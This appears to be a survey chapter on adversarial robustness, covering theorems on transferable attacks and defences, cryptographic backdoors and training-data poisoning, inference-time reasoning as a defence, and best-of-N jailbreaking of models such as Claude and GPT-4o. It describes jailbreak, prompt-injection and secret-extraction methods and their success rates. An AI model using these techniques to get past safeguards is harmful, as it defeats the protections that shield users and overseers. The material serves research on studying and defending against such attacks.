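### Three ways to win

Głuch and colleagues describe the contest as a protocol between Alice, who attacks, and Bob, who defends. Each player is a circuit of limited size that can draw labelled examples from the task. Alice sends Bob a batch of inputs to classify. Let ε be the error rate that a learner can reach on natural inputs. A task may allow one or more of three schemes.

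- In an adversarial defence, Bob publishes a classifier with error at most ε, and Alice studies it before choosing her batch. Bob wins if the classifier gets at most 7ε of the batch wrong or if he raises an alarm, but he mustn't raise it too often on natural batches.
- In a transferable attack, Alice sends her batch without seeing any model. She wins if every Bob up to a given size gets more than 2ε of it wrong and none of them can tell it from natural data.
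- In a watermark, Alice publishes a classifier with error at most ε, along with a batch that small Bobs can't answer correctly or tell from natural data, even with her classifier in hand. A Bob as large as Alice can answer it by training a model from scratch.

A watermark lets Alice recognise a stolen copy of her model, because on the secret batch the copy makes mistakes that an independently trained model wouldn't make.

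The name "transferable" comes from the observation that an image made to fool one neural network often fools others. The definition here is much stricter, because one attack procedure has to fool every defender within the size limit, including defenders designed with that procedure in mind.

### At least one scheme always exists

Let S be a budget, and take any classification task that circuits of size about √S/log S can learn to error ε. Głuch and colleagues proved that at least one of the following exists:

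- a watermark of size S against Bobs smaller than about √S/log S
- a defence of size O(S), meaning at most a constant times S, against Alices smaller than about √S/log S
- a transferable attack of size S against Bobs of size S.

As a rule of thumb, a defender with a computing budget of about T² can build a defence against an attacker with a budget of T, whenever one exists. Against an attacker with a million operations, the defender would therefore budget about a trillion. Under this rule, if a procedure with a budget of T² fails to produce a defence, that is evidence that the task has a transferable attack.

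The theorem is weaker than the rule. It proves that a suitable circuit exists but gives no practical way to find it, so an attempt may fail even though one exists. The guaranteed defence may raise a false alarm on up to 11/24 (about 46%) of natural batches, and an attacker may get past it unnoticed just as often. The guaranteed attack may succeed only one time in eight. The proof treats each input length separately, so it guarantees only that one of the three schemes works at a third of all input lengths, which may not include the length a developer uses.

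### Simple tasks have a defence against everyone

For some tasks, the defender needs no computing advantage. Głuch and colleagues proved that a polynomial-size defence works even against attackers with unlimited computing power if the true rule belongs to a class whose VC dimension (the largest number of points it can label in every possible way) is at most polynomial in the input length.

In a simple case from Gluch and colleagues, the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 999,999, and the true label is 0 below some unknown threshold and 1 from there upwards. The VC dimension is 1, because a threshold can give any single number either label but can't label a smaller number 1 and a larger number 0. In Bob's training data, the largest number with label 0 is 412,300 and the smallest with label 1 is 412,500. He sets his own threshold just above 412,300 and flags every input from 412,301 to 412,499,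 because either label would fit the training data.

Bob can be wrong only about numbers between 412,300 and 412,500, and he flags all of those, so no amount of computing power lets Alice fool him with an input he doesn't flag. With 10,000 random training examples, the range he flags contains about 200 of the million numbers on average, or only 0.02% of natural inputs.

The general version needs far more data. For VC dimension d, Głuch and colleagues use d·log²(d)/ε³ training examples and a batch of the same size. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters. At d = 1 billion and ε = 1%, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ examples. Bob must also be able to efficiently find classifiers that fit his data, which can be intractable for rich classes.

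### The watermark drops out

In 2026, Gluch and colleagues showed that two of the three schemes are enough. Their lemma covers every size function S and every classification task that circuits of size √S/(4 log S) can learn, provided that circuits of size at most S can run the learned models. At least one of the following exists:

- a transferable attack of size O(S) against defenders of size o(√S), or
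- an adversarial defence of size O(S) against attackers of size o(√S).

Here o(√S) means a size that becomes a vanishing fraction of √S as the inputs grow.

They also changed the definition of a defence. Bob now publishes a flagging rule along with his model and keeps only some random bits private. The defence holds if, for every attacker within the size limit, either the model is mostly correct on the attacker's inputs or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

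The three-way theorem implied a weaker version of this result. Alice can turn a watermark into a transferable attack by sending the batch and withholding the classifier, because if Bob can't correct the mistakes with the classifier, he can't correct them without it. But Gluch and colleagues compare the two results at the same attack strength and show that this conversion gives poor guarantees.

| Result | Error rate the attack forces, at least | Change in flag rate the attack causes, at most | Error rate the defence allows, at most | Change in flag rate the defence detects, at least |
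|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way theorem | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.0005 |
| 2026 lemma | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.001 |
| Three-way theorem | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.000005 |
| 2026 lemma | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00005 |

In the first row, a defender might flag the attacker's inputs 58 percentage points more often than natural ones, so the attack is hardly hidden. Under the 2026 lemma, this gap falls to 2 points. Under the three-way theorem, the second and third numbers in a row always add up to more than 1, so either the attack or the defence has a weak guarantee.

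The new constants are better but still modest. With two possible labels, a coin flip is wrong half the time, so a guarantee of at most 54% errors is useless. The last row's limit of 25% is useful, but the only sign of an attack may be a change of 0.00005 in the flag rate. If Bob flags about half of all inputs, he would have to count flags on roughly 100 million of them to detect that change. Other constants can weaken the attack guarantee instead. With a natural error rate of 0.1%, the lemma's defence can keep errors under attack below 2.5%, but the lemma's transferable attack forces an error rate of only 1%.

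By the lemma, for each task, at least one of the attacker and the defender can win with a quadratic computing advantage, but not necessarily both. If it is the defender who can, an attacker with the square of the defender's budget may still have no attack that works on every such defender.

Gluch and colleagues overstate the result when they call it good news either way, arguing that if no defence exists, there is no point in trying harder with the same resources. A defender may well want to reduce the damage from an attack that forces 10% errors, and the lemma doesn't cover a defender whose computing budget matches the attacker's.

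### How the proof works

The absence of a transferable attack doesn't immediately give a defence. Suppose Alice has two attacks and Bob has two defences, each of which stops a different one of the attacks. Bob has no defence that stops both attacks, even though neither attack beats both defences. If Bob chooses his defence by tossing a coin, he stops each attack half the time. If Alice does the same with her attacks, no defence stops her more than half the time.

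John von Neumann's 1928 min-max theorem extends this to every finite zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Bob can commit to a random mixture of strategies that guarantees him at least a certain average payoff, and Alice can commit to one that holds him to at most the same amount. This amount is called the value of the game.

Gluch and colleagues apply the theorem to an enormous table. It has one row for every small attacker, a circuit that outputs an input, and one column for every small defender, a circuit that outputs a label and a flag. The table is finite because there are only finitely many circuits of a given size. Leaving out a factor close to 1, each entry pays Bob

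Pr[Bob's label is correct]/(1 − c) + (change in flag rate)/u,

where c is the error rate that a transferable attack should force and u is the change in flag rate that it may cause.

If the value is below 1, Alice has a mixture that keeps this sum below 1 against every small Bob. Neither term is negative, so both are below 1. This means Bob is wrong more than a fraction c of the time and his flag rate changes by less than u, so Alice's mixture is a transferable attack.

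If the value is at least 1, Bob has a mixture that does well against every small Alice. He turns it into a published defence in three steps.

1. He trains an ordinary classifier f and publishes it.
2. He draws a defender B from his mixture and tosses a coin, keeping both results private.
3. On heads, he flags an input if B's flag marks it as suspicious. On tails, he flags it if B and f give different labels.

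If B's flags reveal a given small Alice, the first check also reveals her, but at half strength because Bob uses it only half the time. Otherwise, B must label most of her inputs correctly. If f gets many of them wrong, the second check reveals her, because f and B often disagree on her inputs but rarely on natural ones, where both are usually right. If f gets few of them wrong, the published model is robust against her.

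Unlike the attackers in the table, who see no model, this Alice can study f. In the proof, an attacker in the table therefore trains a classifier the same way Bob does and then runs Alice's attack on it. This is one reason the lemma requires the task to be learnable by small circuits.

The second check also requires every input to have a unique correct label, so that if f and B give different labels, at least one of them is wrong. In a generative task such as translation, two different outputs can both be right, so a disagreement wouldn't imply an error and the proof fails.

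The square comes from the size of the mixtures. A perfect mixture might contain a huge number of circuits, but Lipton and Young proved in 1994 that a small sample is nearly as good. If the opponent has K strategies, then ln(K)/(2γ²) circuits, chosen with equal probability, can guarantee a payoff within a fraction γ of the payoff's range from the perfect mixture's. There are at most (3m²)^m opposing circuits with m gates, so ln(K) is at most on the order of m log m. Storing that many m-gate circuits and selecting one takes on the order of m² log² m gates. Setting this equal to S makes m about √S/log S.

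The quadratic gap therefore comes from combining many small circuits into one, and a cleverer construction might need a smaller gap. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether any classification task has neither an attack nor a defence when the gap is smaller.

### What the square root would mean in practice

If a defender can use 10²⁶ operations, the rule, taken literally, covers only attackers who can use fewer than about 10¹³. A language model with 100 billion parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token, or 200 billion per token, so it can generate about 50 tokens with 10¹³ operations. The guarantee would therefore not cover an attacker who had such a model write a short paragraph.

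The calculation leaves out too much for the lemma to support it, even as an estimate. The logarithm alone makes a large difference. In base 2, the formal limit on attackers at S = 10²⁶ is about 9 × 10¹⁰, which is less computation than half a token requires.

The constant hidden in O(S) is much larger. For the last row of the table, 1/(2γ²) is about 800 million under the proof's bounds. A mixture of circuits with 1,000 gates each could need about 10¹³ members, or 10¹⁶ gates in total, whereas squaring 1,000 gives only one million.

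The answer also depends on the unit of measurement. Circuit size counts logic gates, whereas computing budgets usually count arithmetic operations. If one arithmetic operation takes 1,000 gates, the defender's 10²⁶ operations become 10²⁹ gates, and the square root is about 3 × 10¹⁴ gates, or 3 × 10¹¹ operations. This change of unit alone lowers the attacker's limit from 50 tokens to fewer than two.

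The lemma also applies only if circuits of size √S/(4 log S) can learn the task. If training the model takes 10²⁶ operations, S must exceed 10⁵², which is far more computation than anyone can perform. Even then, the guarantee is asymptotic in the input length, and the scheme may work at only half of the lengths.

The proof gives one way to build a defence, and a defence designed for a particular task could need far less computation, as the threshold example shows. The results therefore don't show that real defenders are at such a large disadvantage.

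### Encryption in the attacker's hands

Transferable attacks exist on some tasks, where the attacker needs no computing advantage. Gluch and colleagues built such an attack from public-key encryption. Each input consists of a public key, a visible bit and an encrypted bit that only the holder of the secret key can read. The correct label is the encrypted bit. The two bits are always equal in natural data, so a classifier that reads the visible bit always labels that data correctly.

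Alice copies the public key from a natural input. She then picks a random visible bit and encrypts another random bit, so the two differ half the time. Bob would have to break the encryption to guess the encrypted bit better than chance or to notice that the bits don't always match. Every polynomial-size Bob is therefore wrong on about half of her inputs and can't tell them from natural ones. Alice only has to draw one example and encrypt one bit.

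The same trick works with any classification task. The designer attaches a public key and an encrypted 0 to every natural input. The correct label is now the original label, reversed if the encrypted bit is 1, so natural inputs keep their labels. Alice attaches an encrypted random bit instead, and nobody without the secret key can tell whether the label has changed. Therefore, even a task with an excellent defence has a modified version with a transferable attack.

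As with the signature constructions, the modified task is artificial. The right answer to Alice's inputs depends on something only the holder of the secret key can see, whereas people can usually see what a photograph shows.

The earlier construction, by Głuch and colleagues, uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre divides them into two classes. Half of the natural inputs are encrypted and half are not. Alice uses about 1/ε examples to estimate the line, then picks a point very close to it. To match the natural proportions, she sends that point encrypted half the time and an ordinary unencrypted point otherwise. The encryption hides how close her chosen point is to the line, so Bob has no reason to suspect it.

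To classify such points reliably, Bob would have to locate the line much more precisely than Alice did. She defeats every Bob whose budget is below a limit of order 1/ε². At ε = 0.1%, an attacker with a budget of about 1,000 can beat defenders with budgets of around a million, but Bob gets only about 0.5% of her inputs wrong, a smaller share than in the later construction. The three-way theorem does not cover this task, because each encrypted input has many valid encrypted answers.

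Głuch and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If an attacker no larger than the defenders has a transferable attack, then natural batches and attack batches differ substantially, yet circuits of the defenders' size can't tell them apart. Cryptographers use such pairs of distributions to build pseudorandom generators, which suggests that only computationally complex tasks allow these attacks. The standard construction doesn't automatically work here, because producing the batches requires access to examples from the task. The converse doesn't cover attackers larger than the defenders, so an attack that exists only because of a quadratic gap needn't involve cryptography.

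### Flaws planted in training

Cryptography can also help an attacker who controls the model. For example, a dishonest trainer can use digital signatures to build undetectable backdoors. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

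A different result holds for flaws that enter a model through poisoned training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who labels training examples according to a secret rule, so that the model misbehaves on inputs that satisfy the rule. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule to the same accuracy. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't enter the model this way.

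Here the defender needs at most as much computation as the attacker, not the square of that amount. Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's success rose together with the defender's ability to recover the rule. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. No configuration produced a flaw that the attacker could use but the defender couldn't recover.

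The argument covers only rules that reach the model through the labels. It leaves out attackers who write a flaw into the weights or manipulate the randomness of training, which is how the known undetectable backdoors work. The defender must also have full access to the model and enough labelled examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the flaw. Access to the weights doesn't provide those examples, and an attacker can make triggering inputs hard to find by choosing a rare trigger.

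## Can computing after the input arrives beat a fixed model?

In the defences from the previous section, the defender publishes a model and answers every input with it. A defender can also keep computing after the input arrives. For example, Counter-Attack attacks each input before deciding whether to flag it, and a reasoning language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Gluch and colleagues constructed a task on which such a defender withstands attackers that defeat every fixed model that runs on less than a certain amount of compute.

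### Training first, answering later

They call such a defence active. The contest has three steps:

1. In the training phase, the defender learns from labelled examples, publishes a model and a flagging rule, and keeps a private string.
2. The attacker studies the model and the rule, then sends an input.
3. In the inference phase, the defender computes an answer to that input, and may draw new examples to do so.

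On natural inputs, both the published model and the inference phase must be mostly correct. Against attackers, the test is the same as for a fixed defence, except that the inference phase, not the published model, produces the answers.

A defender might try to get around this distinction by publishing the whole inference procedure as the model. The definition therefore limits the number of gates needed to run the model on one input. If the inference procedure fits within that limit and needs no secrets or new examples, the defender can publish it and gains nothing by being active.

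### The running-time separation

Let S be the training budget and E the evaluation cost of the published model, with E much smaller than √S. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues proved that there is a generative task with two properties:

- An active defender who trains with O(S) gates and spends √S · poly(n) gates on the input withstands every attacker of size O(S).
- Every fixed defence of size O(S) loses to some attacker of size √S · E · poly(n).

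Here poly(n) is a factor that grows polynomially with the input length n. If we ignore such factors and set S to 10¹² and E to 10⁴, the active defender uses a million extra gates on the input, a millionth of the training budget, and withstands attackers as large as the whole training run. Every fixed defence with the same training budget loses to some attacker with 10¹⁰ gates, 1% of that budget.

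The square root is a slight underestimate. The exact exponent is 1/(2η), where η lies between ½ and 1 and measures how well the underlying computation resists being sped up by parallel processing. With η = 0.9, the active defender needs about S^0.56 gates for the input, and the theorem covers only fixed models that take less than about S^0.44 computation to evaluate.

The theorem depends on the limit on E. On this task, a fixed model that could use as much computation on each input as the active defender could carry out the inference phase itself and would be just as safe. The theorem shows only that a defender with a training budget of O(S) can't use training to replace computation on the input.

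### A computation that nobody can finish in advance

The task relies on a long computation that nobody can speed up much by running steps in parallel. A machine starts from a public string and moves from one state to the next. The level ℓ of a state is the number of steps the machine took to reach it.

An input consists of a state, its level ℓ and a short certificate that the state is correct. A valid answer is a certified state at least √ℓ levels further on, up to a very high cap. For an input at level 100, for example, any certified state from level 110 up to the cap is valid. Every valid answer has the same form as an input, so it can serve as the next input.

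The certificates come from a technique called incrementally verifiable computation. Anyone can check a certificate quickly, and anyone who runs the machine one step further can update the certificate with roughly as much computation as that step took. But producing a certified state at level one million from scratch takes nearly as much work as running the machine for a million steps.

Most natural inputs have low levels. Half are at level 1, a quarter are at level 2, and so on, which leaves fewer than one in a trillion above level 40. A model that stores a few certified states from higher levels can answer almost all natural inputs.

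A flagging rule could easily recognise an attacker's input by its high level. To prevent this, half of the natural inputs are encrypted with a form of fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a model compute a valid encrypted answer without learning the level.

Encryption could also hinder the attacker, who needs to know whether the model's encrypted answers are valid. Gluch and colleagues solved this problem with identity-based encryption, in which every identity (an arbitrary string) has its own secret key. Each encrypted natural input comes with the key of some other identity. An attacker who collects these keys can encrypt questions under the matching identities, decrypt the model's answers and check them. If the attacker could check only unencrypted answers, a defender could publish a model that did better on encrypted inputs, and the attacker wouldn't know where it failed.

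### Exhausting the model with its own answers

The attacker starts with a natural input, encrypts it and runs the model on it. If the answer is valid, the attacker uses it as the next question. Each round adds at least √ℓ to the level ℓ, which raises √ℓ by about ½, so after m rounds the level is at least about m²/4. Reaching level one million takes at most about 2,000 rounds.

The model must fail at some point. Training could run the machine for at most about S steps, and running a model that needs little computation about √S times adds less than S more. If every answer stayed valid, training and the attack together would have reached a level that requires more computation than they could do.

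When the attacker finds a question that the model fails on, they send a fresh encryption of it half the time and an ordinary unencrypted input the other half, to match the natural mix. The flagging rule has no access to the level, so it can't distinguish these inputs from natural ones. Because the model may fail on only some encryptions of a question, the attacker tests many encryptions of each question before choosing it. This testing almost guarantees an error rate of at least 50% on the encrypted questions, or about 25% overall.

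An active defender can answer the question that defeats the fixed model. Suppose training ran the machine for a million steps, and the attacker sends a certified state at level 1,000,000. A valid answer must be at level 1,001,000 or higher. The fixed model has no stored state at that level or above, and it doesn't have enough compute to run another 1,000 steps. The active defender starts from the attacker's state and runs the machine 1,000 steps further, under encryption if necessary. To make the defender run twice as many steps, the attacker would have to supply a state at four times the level, and an attacker of size O(S) can't get far beyond level S.

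### The same result for numbers of examples

In a second task, the scarce resource is examples instead of running time. The level ℓ is now a number of different digital signatures. Each natural example contains a new signature, and only the holder of the signing key can make more. The certificate is a zero-knowledge proof that its maker knew ℓ different signatures. The proof doesn't reveal the signatures, so seeing it doesn't help anyone make a proof for a higher level.

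An active defender who has K training examples and draws O(√K) new ones after the input arrives can withstand every polynomial-size attacker who sees at most K/4 examples. But every fixed defence that uses at most K examples loses to an attacker who draws on the order of √K · log² n examples.

If K = 1,000,000, the defender keeps 250,000 signatures from training and publishes proofs up to that level. The attacker can't go higher than level 250,000, so the hardest question needs an answer at level 250,000 + √250,000 = 250,500. The defender draws 4,000 new examples, takes 500 new signatures from them, and proves knowledge of all 250,500.

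This result holds even if the fixed model can use any polynomial amount of computation, because it still can't make new signatures. But the defender needs a trustworthy source of new examples after the attack has begun.

### Neither a transferable attack nor a fixed defence

On the running-time task, every fixed model that uses little compute has an attack that defeats it. But no single attack of size O(S) defeats every defender of size √S · poly(n). The inference phase uses nothing from training, so it can work alone as a defender of that size, and it withstands attackers of size O(S) who see the published model. It also withstands transferable attacks, because an attacker who sees no model is no stronger than one who sees the published model and ignores it.

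The task therefore has neither a transferable attack nor a fixed defence at these budgets. This is consistent with the result that every learnable classification task has one or the other, because that result requires a quadratic gap in computing power and the gap here is slightly smaller.

The argument also depends on the task being generative. On a classification task, the defender could run the inference phase inside the flagging rule and flag inputs on which its answer differs from the published model's, as in the proof of the classification result. This turns any active defence for classification into a fixed defence of about the combined size, although the flagging rule then does the extra computation on each input. On the running-time task, this check fails because two different states can both be valid answers.

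Gluch and colleagues leave two main questions open. One is whether every learnable generative task has a transferable attack or a fixed defence when one side has a quadratic advantage, or at least some polynomial one. The other is whether a classification task can lack both when the advantage is less than quadratic.

They also point out that their active defender never uses the published model to answer. It runs a separate, certified computation, whereas a reasoning language model runs the same trained network for longer. They don't know whether any task requires a robust defender to reuse the trained model.

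Practical attempts to defend image classifiers by computing on each input have a poor record. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues, in which none of the tested defences improved on fixed ones once attackers took them into account, and all of them made the classifier slower.

### More reasoning in OpenAI's models

The theorem gives formal support to an effect that Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI measured in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied how much two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering, without training the models against the attacks.

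In one group of experiments, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore any text between two tags. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer with either 42, the right answer plus 1, or the right answer times 7. Some attacks filled the space with many examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure.

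Longer lists of examples helped the attacker, but for any fixed length, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more, sometimes after an initial rise. More reasoning also protected the models against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. When web pages contained instructions to output "COMPROMISED", enough reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

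Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 22.6 at the highest, and between 15.6 and 16.8 at the other three. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the differences among the middle levels may be noise. When the testers tried prompts that had worked at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

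The theorem makes gains like these plausible but doesn't predict their size. Zaremba and colleagues measured attack effort by prompt length or the number of attempts or optimisation steps, and defence effort by the amount of reasoning. Without a common unit, their results can't show whether a defender needs only the square root of the attacker's computation.

More reasoning didn't help when the rules were ambiguous. A language model that rewrote forbidden requests succeeded within a few attempts however much the target model reasoned, often by removing any sign of bad intent. In one case, a model described in general terms how people had plagiarised in the past, and the automatic grader counted this as a violation. Zaremba and colleagues blamed a mismatch between the grader and the models' policies. The theorem doesn't cover ambiguous rules, because every answer in its task is either valid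 or invalid. More reasoning did help against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks.

Attackers can also interfere with the model's reasoning. A "think less" prompt made o1-mini reason much less and fail more often, though o1-preview was mostly unaffected. At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suspected that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, but a confusing input could also cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer. In the theorem, by contrast, the defender runs a fixed procedure that the attacker can't shorten or disrupt.

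The strongest attack required access to the model's parameters. Language models turn each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, and this attacker could supply any numbers. A few of these artificial words brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. When Zaremba and colleagues limited the numbers to a normal size, more reasoning helped the model resist, but the attack still succeeded with enough artificial words.

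### When the attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI hid these models' reasoning from users, but users can read the reasoning of many open models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut a model off when it reached its budget, and added the word "Wait" if it was about to stop early.

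The models mostly improved when judged only by their final answers. As its budget grew, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and resisted about 80% of attempts to extract a secret, up from about 60%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

Wu and colleagues then judged the reasoning text, as if the attacker could read it. For the model R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases in which the planted instruction did not affect the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%. Resistance to secret extraction fell by roughly 60%, and the models' scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

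Part of this decline comes from how it is measured, because a longer text has more chances for a mistake. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of revealing a secret, a 100-token text would reveal it about 1% of the time and a 16,000-token text about 80% of the time. Wu and colleagues add that the decline matters most when the attacker wants something the text contains, such as a password or instructions for making a bomb. An attacker who plants an instruction usually cares only about the final output.

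Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove every risk, since a model may use tools while it reasons. In a simulation of this, a Phi-4 reasoning model avoided unsafe tool calls in 100% of cases with a budget of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with a budget of 8,000. Hidden reasoning can also leak. Wu and colleagues report that participants in a public competition extracted it from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

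Among the active defenders in the theorems, visible working would hurt only those that hold secrets. The defender in the running-time task has none, so an attacker would learn nothing useful by watching. In the signature task, an attacker who saw the defender's 250,000 stored signatures could combine them with 250,000 others and ask a question at level 500,000, which the defender couldn't answer.

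### Gains that depend on earlier training

In an experiment by Zaremba and colleagues, more reasoning only slightly improved a model's resistance to images altered to fool it. The attacks' success rate fell from 46% to 39% and then levelled off, according to *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025). McDonald, Lei and colleagues proposed that extra computation helps more when the training data resemble the attacked input, because the model can then still follow instructions when processing that input.

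To test this, they compared three versions of LLaVA, a small model that reads images and text: one with no training against attacks, one with light training and one with heavy training. An attacker with full access to the model altered a picture step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as calling a football a cube. As a defence, the prompt described the object correctly and told the model to trust the text over the image. Repeating the description made the model process more text. The table gives the number of steps the attacker needed, averaged over four pictures and three properties of each object.

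| Training against attacks | No defensive text | Description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At a quarter of the perturbation budget, the lightly trained model also gained more, from 18.8 steps to 27.2, and the attacker never fooled the heavily trained model within 100 steps.

Repeating a description adds computation, but the text also gives away the right answer, so McDonald and colleagues also tested step-by-step reasoning on 200 altered photographs. It raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% without training against attacks, from 56% to 65.5% with light training, and from 62% to 73% with heavy training. Only the last two gains met their standard for statistical significance. With so few images, though, the difference between the 6.5-point and 9.5-point gains could be due to chance.

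Evidence from two larger models without this training was mixed. Step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of a 90-billion-parameter Llama model by only 0.5 points on the altered images and by 5 points on clean ones. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 5 points on altered images and 10.5 on clean ones. In a separate test, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained significantly from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after McDonald and colleagues trained its image-processing part to resist attacks. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers may not hold for current ones.

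In these experiments, training affected how much the extra computation helped. The running-time theorem doesn't explain this, because its active defender could skip training and still answer the attacker's questions. An explanation would probably need a task on which the defender has to reuse the trained model, and Gluch and colleagues left open whether one exists.

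## How does jailbreak success grow with the number of attempts?

A defender can use more computation on an input by reasoning about it for longer, while the simplest way for an attacker to use more is to try again. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-of-N attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and found that its success rate rises along a smooth curve over thousands of attempts.

### The 2024 experiments

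Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests for testing language models. For each request, a program made random surface changes that left the text readable, sent the altered request to the model and passed the reply to a judge, GPT-4o with grading instructions. The program repeated this with new random changes until the judge classified a reply as harmful or N attempts had failed. The attack needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't use the results of failed attempts to choose later changes.

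When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, was asked once with unmodified requests, only one of the 159 succeeded (0.6%). The attack raised the success rate to 41% with 100 attempts per request and 78% with 10,000. With 10,000 attempts, it also succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, another leading model of 2024, and on at least 50% for every text model tested, including one with a strong open-source defence.

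On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the eventual successes came within the first 100 attempts, but on the Gemini models only 22% to 30% did. With 7,200 attempts, the attack also succeeded on 56% of requests given to GPT-4o as pictures and 71% of requests given to Gemini 1.5 Flash as recorded speech.

### The fitted curve and its forecasts

Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate with a power law:

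−log(ASR) = aN^(−b).

The logarithm is natural, and the left side is 0 when every request succeeds. The constant a sets its value at one attempt, and b sets how quickly further attempts help. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −b. Many models had similar slopes, but their values of a varied widely.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate (ASR) was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. The curve −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where N is the number of attempts, fits these two rates with a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by about 1.9. The curve gives 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000, and reaches 99% only at about a billion attempts per request. Hughes and colleagues suggested that the attack may eventually succeed on any request, but they tested only up to 10,000 attempts.

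When fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, the formula predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text, and at 7,200 for pictures and speech, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for pictures and 2.5 for speech). These forecasts are useful but imprecise, since the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by only about 16 points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. They were also consistently too low for models with high final rates, so a defender who relied on them would have underestimated how vulnerable the weakest models were.

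The exponent may not be constant. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues from tests on five small open models that it increases as N grows. If so, forecasts that assume a fixed exponent would be too low, as many from 2024 were. Biroli's model, fitted to at most 100 variants of each request, predicted success rates at up to 10,000 variants. However, most of those experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the words rather than changing the text.

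### What the random changes add

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so an attacker could keep sending the same request. Hughes and colleagues tried this as a control, with 500 attempts per request. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the unchanged text succeeded for about 7% of requests, compared with 24% with random changes to the text. Across the three text models compared, the changes multiplied the success rate by between 3.5 and 22. When the requests were pictures, the control never succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

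They also ran the attack with the model's temperature set to 0, which removes almost all randomness from its choice of words. On text, this lowered the final success rate by less than one percentage point for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random changes to the input can therefore account for much of the attack's success even when the model's own randomness is almost gone.

Prompts that had succeeded once worked only about 20% of the time overall when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. For text, the average success rate on resending ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also found no significant link between the changes that worked and the content of the request. But some requests were consistently harder than others, and these were largely the same across most models.

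The attack therefore works mostly by sampling many times from a varied set of inputs and replies. ASR@N counts a request as broken if any of the N attempts succeeds, which is the right measure if the attacker needs a piece of information only once, but overstates the danger if the attacker needs the same prompt to keep working.

### Judges make more mistakes as attempts multiply

Nobody can read millions of replies, so these experiments rely on automatic judges. Suppose a judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful. A model that refused every time would appear to have an attack success rate of 0.01% with one attempt per request, but about 63% with 10,000 attempts.

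Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, without any changes. With one reply per request, all three of their automatic judges put the success rate at 0%. With 100 replies per request, the results were as follows:

| Judge | Requests with at least one success |
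|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with detailed grading criteria | 50% |
| Informal human review | about 42% |

The phrase search counted any reply without a standard refusal as a success, including incoherent text. The human figure is also rough, because it rests on one author's judgement, but if it is approximately right, much of the rise from 0% is real, and a single refusal was poor evidence that the model would keep refusing.

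Hughes and colleagues checked for false successes by reading every reply their judge flagged. They counted a reply as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. This manual review makes their rates more trustworthy, but it also distorts the curve at large N. The program stopped making attempts at a request once the judge flagged a reply. If a person then overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure, even though the remaining attempts were never made. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening of the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this, so the true rates for those models may be higher.

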